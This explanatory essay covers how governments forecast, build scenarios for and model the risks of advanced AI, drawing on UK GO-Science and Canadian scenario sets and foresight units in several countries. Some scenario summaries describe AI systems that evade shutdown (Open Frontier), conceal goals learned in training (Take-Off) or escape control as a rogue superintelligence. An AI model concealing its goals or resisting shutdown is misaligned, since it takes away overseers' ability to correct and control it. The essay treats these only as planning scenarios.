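# How Governments Plan for Transformative Technologies and Model Their Risks over Decades

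## What foresight, planning and risk modelling mean in government

Governments often have to make decisions whose effects will arrive after the decision-makers have left office. They have several methods for making such decisions about technologies that could change a whole economy, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. A long-range state plan is a government document that sets technology goals years ahead and assigns money or duties to reach them. Risk modelling means mapping the ways a danger could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. All three produce a document about the future, but their differences become clear when several people have to answer the same question, such as what a government should do in 2026 about AI in 2040.

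### Four answers to one question

A forecaster estimates the probability that an outcome will happen by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reported what a standing panel of AI specialists thought in April and May 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The panel used a scale that ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

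An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether any available policy would change that number. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts. They would rather see conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outlook changes if a government invests, regulates or negotiates in a particular way.

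A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, and it has no probability attached unless its author states one. A set of scenarios for 2040 might include one in which a handful of companies run systems that do most office work, and another in which progress stalled around 2030 and cheap, mediocre models are everywhere. Officials then ask how a proposed policy would fare in each. Defence ministries already work this way. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, and they recommend treating forecasts of very capable AI the same way, as material for scenarios.

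A plan sets out what the government itself will do, such as training a set number of engineers by 2030, or building a national computing centre and making one ministry responsible for it. Unlike a forecast, which fails when events turn out differently, a plan can fail even with a good target if it never gets the money. Most plans also rest on an unwritten forecast that the chosen technology will still matter once the money has been spent.

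Risk modelling estimates how likely harm is and how bad it would be. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist that a risk model needs two linked parts: the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimates of likelihood and severity for those steps. Risk modellers often call this chain of steps a scenario, but the term "risk pathway" avoids confusion with foresight scenarios, which describe whole worlds. Touzet and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of treating a test score as an estimate of harm. A high score on a test of hacking skill measures a source of risk and is an input to a risk model, but how much harm follows depends on who uses the system, against which targets, and by what route.

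For all four, the quality of the work is separate from whether any public body has to produce it and whether anyone has to act on it. Excellent scenarios may change nothing if no ministry has to read them, and a body that is legally required to publish a risk assessment may publish a bad one every year.

### Risk as three questions

Touzet and colleagues build on the definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by the American risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Kaplan and Garrick first distinguish risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, like the ocean. Crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk, while crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't, and this is a simple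 argument for government foresight.

An analyst who wants to state a risk then has to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible event gives a triplet, made up of a pathway *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

As an example with invented figures, suppose analysts consider AI-assisted attacks on a country's electricity grid over one year and treat the outcomes as mutually exclusive.

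| Pathway ends in | Probability in a year | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city without power for a day | 0.02 | 5 | 0.0211 |
| A region without power for a week | 0.001 | 400 | 0.0011 |
| The whole country without power for a month | 0.0001 | 50,000 | 0.0001 |

Many engineers define risk more simply, as probability multiplied by consequence. *Definition of Risk*, a page in a TU Delft online textbook, describes this version as often used. Multiplying along each row of the table and adding the results gives 5.5 deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick think this definition is misleading, because nobody dies in about 98 years out of 100, and about nine-tenths of the 5.5 comes from the rarest row. A hazard that reliably killed five or six people every year would produce nearly the same figure, but a sensible government would prepare for the two differently.

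They would keep the whole last column and plot it against damage. The resulting "risk curve" shows the chance of a loss of any given size or greater. They recommend a family of curves instead of a single one, because analysts are usually unsure of the probabilities themselves and the family shows that uncertainty.

One objection to all such lists is that they leave out whatever nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point when answering critics of a well-known American study of nuclear reactor safety. They proposed adding a final category, "other", for every pathway missing from the list, and asking what probability to assign it. There is always some evidence for this estimate, because nothing in that category has happened yet. They also observed that a risk analysis of any alternative to building reactors would have the same gap, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice.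 Adding an "other" category works best for a technology with a long operating record. A few years without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence when the systems change every few months.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) defined risk narrowly, as uncertainty that someone can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn this year but has a good idea how many will. Knight kept the word uncertainty for cases in which nobody can assemble a group of similar instances, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". AI in 2040 is a clear case, since there are no comparable past cases from which to count how often things went badly.

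Kaplan and Garrick use "risk" and "uncertainty" differently from Knight. For them uncertainty means not knowing, and it becomes risk when loss is possible. An heir waiting to hear whether an estate is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk. They call what can be counted a frequency and reserve "probability" for a number that expresses a state of knowledge, so in their view probabilities are needed precisely when data is insufficient. Knight's position is closer to theirs than it looks, because he accepted that people express their opinions as odds, and that for someone facing a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. People who work on AI risk still disagree about how useful such odds are to governments.

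Later analysts called the hardest cases "deep uncertainty". RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for situations where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to each other, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough, and all three apply to AI. Specialists dispute whether AI that helps with AI research will speed up its own improvement. People also value the outcomes differently, and Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still reach different conclusions.

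The probabilities are no steadier. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart. The median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. The second survey's median date for full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116. The wording of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Loose definitions explain some of the spread, but some remains even among people with similar training in the same organisation who use the same definitions and information.

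### Why technology is hard to plan for over decades

Even good forecasts of AI go out of date faster than governments revise their plans. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel twice, about nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought the most likely outcome was level 8, an impact comparable to electricity's, rose from 38% to 53%. Most individual answers moved by no more than one level, but nine months is a short time compared with a ten-year plan.

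A one-year forecast can look outdated within two months. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from about five. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast much too conservative, though the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

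Naam (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in everyday work than forecasts built on test scores imply, and that the gap is growing. Both complaints may be right, since tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. A labour ministry and a cyber-security agency may well need to plan by different measures. Progress can also come in jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that abruptly became better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

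Better forecasting would remove only part of the difficulty. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government can still steer a technology, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives a political explanation for why control becomes harder, which is that people and institutions adapt to the technology and groups form with an interest in keeping it.

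Suppose a health service lets its hospitals hand patient scheduling to AI agents in 2027. It could then impose almost any condition it liked, but it would have no long record of errors to show which conditions matter. By 2037 it would have that record, but its hospitals would have let their scheduling staff go years earlier, and its suppliers would have a lot to lose from new conditions.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about ways round it. The main one is to favour decisions that people can later correct. This means keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure, and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when planners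 make mistakes. The advice fits poorly with long-range state plans, which often concentrate money on one favoured technology. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest a compatible approach of agreeing in advance on observable events that force a review of the plan, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own.

Political cycles are shorter. Between 2026 and 2040, a country with four-year terms will hold three or four general elections and pass fourteen annual budgets. The cost of preparing falls in this year's budget, while any benefit will come under a later minister. A few countries have tried to tie long-term thinking to these cycles. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2022), a paper for the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, describes how each new Finnish government produces a report on the future, which parties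 can draw on for their next election platforms. Singapore's finance ministry has a foresight unit whose job is to bring work on the future into the budget process. The OECD paper relies heavily on interviews with foresight practitioners, so it is better evidence that these arrangements exist than that they changed spending. A report every four years is also slow for AI. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments would come too late if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

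The last obstacle is that much of the relevant knowledge belongs to private companies. In autumn 2026 the AI company Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examine internal data and interview staff to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

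The public could check little of this. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and wrote that policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. Competition makes this hard to fix voluntarily, since a company that is alone in publishing such figures may help its rivals and attract regulators. Collingridge described an early stage at which nobody could know enough about a technology, whereas AI companies already have some of the information that governments lack.

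### Which public bodies do which job

Specialised agencies with some independence from ministers, such as the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, usually do the forecasting, although research groups outside government produce many of the best-known AI forecasts. Foresight units write scenarios and do horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of change that could matter later. Some sit close to the head of government, like the Centre for Strategic Futures in the Singapore Prime Minister's Office, and others belong to parliament, like Estonia's Foresight Centre. The ministries that will spend the money draw up the plans, generally with the cabinet's approval. A central emergency office commonly ranks national dangers in a risk register, scoring each for likelihood and impact. Touzet and colleagues found that regulation in mature high-risk industries often requires detailed risk models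 of a single technology, but governments have yet to settle who should build such models for AI and who should audit them.

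## How governments build scenarios for a technology

Governments took the scenario method from the military and the oil industry. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) traces it to RAND just after the Second World War, where analysts had found limits to basing decisions on probabilities. Herman Kahn used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. Shell had relied on a detailed forecasting system, but a mid-1960s exercise looking ahead to 2000 led its planners to doubt that the oil market would stay predictable. In 1972 they considered futures in which exporting countries held back supply, and the oil shock a year later made the method famous.

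*Polyscene* (2026), which uses Shell's exercise as its running example, gives criteria for judging scenarios. A scenario should be plausible, meaning that it can happen, but it need not be likely. It should also be internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand. The scenarios in a set should differ from each other, so three versions of the same future with slightly different growth rates would not be enough.

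### Horizon scanning and Delphi surveys

Two other methods often supply material for scenarios. In the first, horizon scanning, officials keep notes on research papers, investment figures and foreign news. A scan in January 2025 might have recorded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. In the second, planners search these notes for critical uncertainties, the factors that are both very important and very uncertain, and build scenarios around them.

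A Delphi survey puts the same questions to a panel of experts several times. Members answer anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a well-known expert. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and members can then revise their own. The answers usually move closer together between rounds, either because people have learned something or because they don't want to disagree with the group, and the final figures don't show which.

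Japan is the standard example of a country that uses Delphi surveys. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has run a national survey asking specialists how important each item on a long list of possible technical developments is and when it will arrive. The survey produces a list of dates, which makes Delphi closer to forecasting than to scenario writing and lets anyone check the dates later. It gives no date for a technology that nobody thought to put on the list.

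### How the UK got from 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote a set of AI scenarios in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method in enough detail to follow each step.

Staff and outside experts first listed 27 uncertainties about AI, such as whether computing power would run short and how the public would feel about the technology. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one, they wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

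The next step was general morphological analysis, a technique for sorting through combinations of factors that are hard to quantify. Analysts take each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and ask whether the two could occur together. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each produce 40 such pairs. If the analysts decide that one pair is impossible, they can rule out all eight combinations that contain it, so a few dozen judgements about pairs can replace checking every complete future. GO-Science used this method to cut the list to 13 scenarios. Experts then voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, which reduced the list to five.

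There are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13, so the vote left plenty of room for taste. The consistency checks also involve judgement. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the same technique for *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) and published some of its reasons for discarding combinations. Its team cut 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. The team ruled out any future in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI can speed up AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as a security priority until then. This is a forecast of how governments behave, and a government could start a race because it wrongly believed its rival was ahead. The team also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant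 to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, though it did not think these futures unlikely.

### The five scenarios of 2026

AI moved so quickly that GO-Science rewrote its whole set of scenarios within three years. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, adds job displacement as a sixth critical uncertainty, because reviewers had pointed out that how widely firms use AI is a separate question from how that use affects jobs. Each uncertainty now has a score from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Checking the scores in pairs would take 375 judgements. GO-Science instead relied on desk research, workshops and peer review, and adapted four of the five scenarios from the earlier set.

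| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science considered plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. They are also fairly rough. For example, Slow Burn scores 3 for access in the main text and 2 in an annex.

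In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good training data run short. AI writes nearly all software, but firms limit what it may do unsupervised, and job losses fall mostly on junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is as capable as in Slow Burn, but freely downloadable models come close to the best commercial ones. Prices are low and Britain depends less on American suppliers, but criminals get the same tools, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then evade shutdown.

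Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of AI capability, with AI able to do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, unemployment stays stable and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and British firms automate as fast as they can. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and the drop in their spending cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought.

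Take-Off is the extreme case. From 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and an American public-private partnership controls them. The leading system has picked up goals during training that it conceals. Officials who fear losing an arms race dismiss the warnings and connect the system to critical infrastructure.

GO-Science recommends three uses for the set. Departments can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there (backcasting). They can see how a sudden shock would change their plans. They can also stress-test a policy by asking how it would do in each scenario. Suppose the Treasury wants to retrain displaced office workers and pay for it with a tax on wages. In Slow Burn, few people would need the scheme. In Augmented Growth, it would probably work well, since new jobs are appearing. In Transformation Economy, it would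 train people for jobs that don't exist, and its funding would shrink as wages fell. The Treasury could see these weaknesses without knowing which future is coming, and could look for a tax that doesn't depend on wages.

The new set has no scenario that combines very capable AI with low adoption, because GO-Science generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more use, an assumption it lists among the limitations. A health service could easily face this combination if AI outperformed its doctors but the service couldn't get it approved, insured or connected to patient records. The set also has no future in which powerful AI is widely available, since the only scenario with a high score for access has the lowest score for capability. The 2023 set covered both cases in one scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. GO-Science merged it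 into Take-Off, where access is tightly controlled and adoption is high.

### Leaving out likelihoods and UK policy

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It argues that under deep uncertainty, collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't settle the matter. But it still judges likelihood when it strikes out "implausible" combinations. Among its key findings, it also expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which implies that the Open Frontier scenario is unlikely.

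The scenarios don't come with probabilities, so people who use them have to supply their own. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it assumed that AI would become highly capable and used only the three scenarios in which it does. That assumption may well be right, but it in effect gives a slowdown a probability of about zero. Because the department didn't write that probability down, it is hard for others to challenge.

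GO-Science also leaves new UK government policy out of its scenarios, so that officials can test different policies against the same background. As a result, every scenario in the 2023 set was unpleasant, because most of the experts GO-Science consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. GO-Science conceded that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030, so none of the five scenarios could come true exactly as written.

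The rule is hard to follow. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. The scenario depends on allies, including the UK's Five Eyes intelligence partners, agreeing on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. A British official who used it to test a proposal for international AI standards would be assuming that the proposal had already succeeded.

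### How the 2023 set had held up by 2026

Each of the 2023 scenarios came with a few "turning points", all set in 2025, that might lead to it. The table compares one turning point from each scenario with what happened, mostly as GO-Science described it in 2026.

| 2023 scenario | Turning point imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict cuts off advanced chips, and open-source developers learn to manage with less computing power | No conflict cut off supplies, but DeepSeek showed how much developers could do cheaply |
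| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrow, specialised AI | Companies kept building general systems, which could carry out much longer tasks |
| AI "Wild West" | Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | China took the lead in freely downloadable models |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A technical breakthrough calms fears that progress is about to stall | Training models to reason before they answer brought large gains |
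| AI Disappoints | An AI bust causes a brief financial crisis | Investment grew, and the leading companies' revenues multiplied |

The result is a mixture, mostly of the Wild West and the Knife's Edge. GO-Science had written that the real future would probably contain elements of all five scenarios. This is sensible advice, but it also makes the scenarios hard to criticize, since almost any course of events will contain something from each of five very different stories.

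A set of scenarios can still be proved wrong if events move outside the range it covers, as happened to the 2023 set within three years. At the lower extreme for capability, AI in 2030 would still be limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026, according to GO-Science, AI systems were carrying out long tasks with little human help. Sixteen of the original 32 combinations included that lower extreme, so half of them had become impossible four years before 2030.

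The most capable AI in the old scenarios is also now closer to the least capable in the new ones. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a system arriving close to 2030 could work on a single task for days or weeks. In the 2026 set, even the slowest trajectory has AI finishing software jobs that would take an experienced person days, though the Knife's Edge system could do this with almost any kind of work. GO-Science cut the capability score of the Wild West's successor from 3 to 1, because a world that had looked like steady progress now looked like a slowdown. A department that planned in 2024 around the middle of the range would have been preparing for something close to what is now the minimum. The new minimum could also prove too low, since it assumes that AI in 2030 can support scientific discoveries but can't drive a breakthrough on its own.

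A set of scenarios can also be wrong about what it holds constant. GO-Science listed trends that it expected in most plausible futures, including steadily better models, a few companies staying at or near the front, and growing harm from AI-assisted deception. These were in effect forecasts, and they held up well. Its choice of uncertainties also did reasonably well, since the 2026 set uses them with small changes. So the 2023 team chose the right uncertainties but badly underestimated how fast AI would advance, which is a serious fault in a tool for deciding how soon to act.

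### Canada's narrower exercise

Canada used scenarios for a single policy area. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Participants received the scenarios beforehand in a background paper. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) explains how the think tank's team built them.

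Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined three uncertainties: how fast AI progresses (five possible speeds), whether people can reliably control the systems, and whether many developers, two or only one lead the field. From the 30 possible combinations, they favoured extreme futures over a balanced selection because extreme futures are harder to handle and get less attention. In AI Stall, progress stops but adoption continues. In Precarious Precipice, AI stays just short of matching people at everything. In the other three scenarios, superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, arrives by 2030. In Hypercompetition, rival powers each control a superintelligence. In Hyperpower, a single company or state controls it, and in Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), nobody does.

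Unlike GO-Science, Cass-Beggs and da Mota say how likely they think some of their scenarios are. They call a stall unlikely given current progress. They also doubt that people could control a superintelligence, but include two scenarios in which people can, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They attach policies to each scenario. "No regrets" policies, such as protecting computer systems against attack, would help in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement that could enforce a halt to superintelligence development, matter mainly in one. Planners normally adopt the no-regrets policies and hold the bets in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both, because AI could advance too quickly for them to prepare later.

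Their main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. The day-long workshop can't show that extreme scenarios deserve the most attention, because the organisers deliberately picked them. The conclusion rests instead on the argument that even a 5% chance of such systems within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. That argument depends on the probability, and someone who thinks it is one in ten thousand could attend the whole workshop without changing their mind.

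The discussion was more useful when it raised issues the participants had not planned to discuss. The group that worked on the AI Stall scenario concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even with no further technical progress. They worried that many organisations would depend on the same few systems, and that security services would adapt too slowly to notice when attackers had gained the advantage. A security ministry could act on these concerns without taking a position on superintelligence.

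### Whether scenario exercises change what people decide

Supporters of scenarios hope that working through several futures will make people less sure of their first guess and help them make sturdier plans. Experiments on forecasting offer little support for this hope. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of research on prediction, describes one in which participants received past sales figures for mobile phones and a computer model's forecast, then made their own forecasts and rated their confidence. Some saw no scenarios, while others saw an optimistic one, a pessimistic one or both. The pessimistic scenario lowered forecasts the most, so participants did respond to the scenarios.

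More worryingly, in another set of experiments, forecasters compared a scenario that contradicted their outlook with their first view and became more confident in their original prediction. Accuracy did not reliably improve either, and the review calls the evidence of benefits "only circumstantial". In work published in 2019, scenarios made forecasts less accurate, and the production orders that participants based on those forecasts moved further from the best choice.

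These results don't transfer neatly to government. A sales forecast can be checked within months, whereas officials use scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan, and a plan can improve even if nobody's forecasts do. Officials also discuss scenarios in groups for hours or days. But if reading a contrary scenario can harden a person's first opinion, the way a workshop is run matters a lot. Asking a team to explain how its own policy failed in Transformation Economy would probably help more than handing out five summaries and asking for comments.

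There is little evidence from real exercises. For the 2023 scenarios, GO-Science commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public ranked priorities for AI, discussed the scenarios and then revisited their rankings. They put safety first and found the risks much easier to imagine than the benefits. GO-Science thought the gloomy scenarios had probably contributed to this, although participants had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing any scenarios. No comparison group discussed AI without scenarios, so nobody can say how much the scenarios changed participants' views.

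GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios and regularly ask for them, but it does not name any decision that changed as a result. In its most detailed example, the health department chose three scenarios, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies about whether they were credible. The UK government could test fairly cheaply whether the scenarios change decisions, by giving them to half of the teams drafting AI policies and asking outsiders who don't know which teams had them to compare the finished plans.

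## Foresight units inside the executive

Somebody has to keep writing scenarios like the British ones and get them to the people who make decisions. Many governments give both jobs to a foresight unit inside the executive, a small staff of typically between ten and a few dozen people who study long-term change for a head of government or a minister. Ministers or senior officials create such a unit with a memo, a decree or a reorganisation, and they can usually close it the same way without asking parliament. The arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and it puts the staff close to power, but it also leaves the unit vulnerable when powerful people lose interest or dislike what they read.

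An early British example was the Central Policy Review Staff, which the prime minister, Edward Heath, created in 1971. It had fewer than twenty people, sat in the Cabinet Office, and was first led by Victor Rothschild, a former head of research at Shell. The team advised the whole cabinet on problems that crossed departments or extended beyond the next election. In 1982 somebody leaked its paper on long-term public spending, which included the option of replacing the tax-funded health service with private insurance. The leak embarrassed Margaret Thatcher's government, and Thatcher, who by then relied more on her own advisers, closed the unit after winning the 1983 election.

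Other governments merge or rename their units instead. OECD researchers describe France Stratégie as an autonomous body that reported directly to the prime minister, made proposals, and evaluated policies at the government's request. In 2025 the government merged it with another planning body.

### How the work reaches a decision

A study commissioned by a minister has a guaranteed reader, but ministers tend to ask about problems they already know they have. A unit can also time its reports for when governments set priorities, such as after a change of government or during the annual budget. Or it can invite the officials who will later draft the policy to help write the scenarios. In *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), the School of International Futures, a British organisation that advises governments on foresight, calls this last approach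 one of the most effective ways to win commitment. Officials are more likely to use an analysis they helped develop.

The most common failure is that nobody asks for the work. According to the School, daily pressures leave little demand for long-term thinking, and even governments with long experience of foresight get less from it than they could. Policymakers told its researchers that they valued foresight, but it was much harder to show that a given piece of work had led to a specific policy change.

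The School's explanation is that the benefits come long after the work is finished. This is plausible, but it also means that for years a unit that achieves nothing looks the same as one whose benefits are slow to appear. This makes a unit hard to defend when a finance ministry is looking for savings.

A foresight unit next to the prime minister can see across the whole government, but the OECD warns that a central body that controls foresight too tightly can become slow and lose touch with what ministries deal with. According to the OECD, Finland has found that foresight works best inside existing structures. Portugal has tried to combine a central unit with close ties to ministries. PlanAPP, a planning and foresight centre that the government set up in March 2021, writes briefs on global trends and coordinates a network of planning and foresight staff from every area of government, with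 a joint team for foresight.

### Singapore

Singapore's defence ministry began trying Shell's scenario methods around 1990, and in 1995 the government opened a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office. The first national scenarios followed in 1997 and dealt with whether people would stay attached to the country. In Hotel Singapore, mobile and well-paid citizens treat the country as a convenient place to stay, and they leave when they get a better offer. In A Home Divided, society splits into groups with little in common.

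Scenarios produced every few years offer little protection against sudden shocks. Singapore had two such shocks. In 2001 police uncovered a plot to bomb foreign embassies, and in 2003 SARS arrived. In 2004 the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme. Its software collects and searches large amounts of published material, and analysts from different agencies use it to compare weak signals that each might have ignored alone. The designers drew partly on Total Information Awareness, an American project to find signs of terrorism in huge databases, which Congress stopped funding in 2003 over privacy fears.

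The Centre for Strategic Futures dates from 2009. Since 2015 it has been part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, so its small staff work alongside the officials who coordinate policy across ministries and settle disputes between them. Its job is to look for blind spots, do open-ended research on long-term questions and teach foresight methods to other civil servants. Besides the national scenarios, it produces a public essay series, as well as studies of the forces likely to shape the country.

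The School of International Futures cites Singapore as an example of the value of foresight, noting that it recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other countries. This is weak evidence, because Singapore paid for part of its 2009 rescue package from reserves built up over decades, and its economy depends heavily on trade, which rebounded strongly in 2010. Long-term thinking no doubt helped build the reserves, but Singapore was saving well before it had a scenario office. There is no well-documented case of a Singaporean law or budget line that exists because of a scenario.

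A foresight unit is also easy to keep going in Singapore because the same party has governed since 1959, so no incoming government has had a reason to close an office its predecessor favoured.

### The United Kingdom

GO-Science, which wrote the AI scenarios, runs a foresight programme that began in 1994 under a Conservative government. The programme has continued under Labour, coalition, Conservative and again Labour governments, with several changes of name, method and parent department. Its mandate is to help departments take long-term evidence into account. One team at GO-Science does the futures work, and the office also organises scientific advice during emergencies. The team publishes scenario sets, long studies of single subjects and a toolkit of methods that other departments use.

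The programme's best-documented effect on policy came from its study of obesity. In October 2007 it projected that 60% of men and 50% of women in Britain could be obese by 2050. It also mapped more than a hundred linked causes, including food prices and street design as well as personal habits. A health minister had sponsored the project from the start, so a department was already waiting for the results. Three months later the government published *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, a £372 million strategy for England that relied openly on the study.

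Ministers had set a target for childhood obesity in 2004, so they would probably have written some strategy without the Foresight study. The study more likely broadened the strategy, which covered schools, transport and food companies as well as the health service. The money ran out in 2011 and the next government wrote its own plan, so the strategy did not last long enough to have much effect. A decade after the study, a larger share of English adults was obese than when it was published.

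Over the same period British governments opened and closed other units. Tony Blair set up a Strategy Unit in 2002 to do long-term work for the prime minister, and the coalition government closed it in 2010. GO-Science survived that change of government, probably in part because it serves the government's chief scientific adviser. That post dates from the 1960s, and ministers need it during epidemics and floods. A foresight team is harder to close when it sits inside an office with other essential work, although it has less direct access to the prime minister.

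### Canada

Policy Horizons Canada started in 1996 as the Policy Research Initiative. It later became part of Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for benefits and job training. It had a few dozen staff and a steering committee of senior civil servants from across government. Its mandate was to help departments make policies that would hold up under disruptive change.

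For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), the unit asked several hundred people inside and outside government how likely each of 35 possible disruptions was, how soon it might happen and how much damage it would do. A world in which people cannot tell what is true ranked first, and AI running wild was also in the top ten. The result is closer to a ranking of risks than to a set of scenarios, and it reflects what respondents worried about, which may not be what is most likely to happen.

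The unit's best-known work is a scenario for 2040, published in January 2025, in which Canadians have largely stopped expecting to do better than their parents and some people hunt and forage to cut their food bills. The unit presented this as a possibility to think about, but it drew attention when the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, used it in that spring's general election as a government warning of where the country was heading under the Liberals. Voters had no reason to know that a scenario isn't a forecast, and any opposition party can make use of an official document that describes a bleak future.

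There is no well-documented case of a Canadian policy that changed because of the unit's work. The unit's distance from the cabinet may be part of the reason. The Privy Council Office worked with an outside think tank for its day of AI and national security scenarios in 2025, even though the government had its own foresight unit.

### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

All three of these programmes lasted for decades without the protection of a strong law, but the United States shows that units inside the executive can also end quickly. The Office of Net Assessment, which the Pentagon set up in 1973, compared American military power with that of rivals and looked for emerging threats and opportunities. Its studies, most of them secret, covered the next 20 to 30 years. The Department of Defense (2026), in its official list of senior posts, records only two permanent directors in more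 than fifty years. Andrew Marshall, the first, served from 1973 to 2015.

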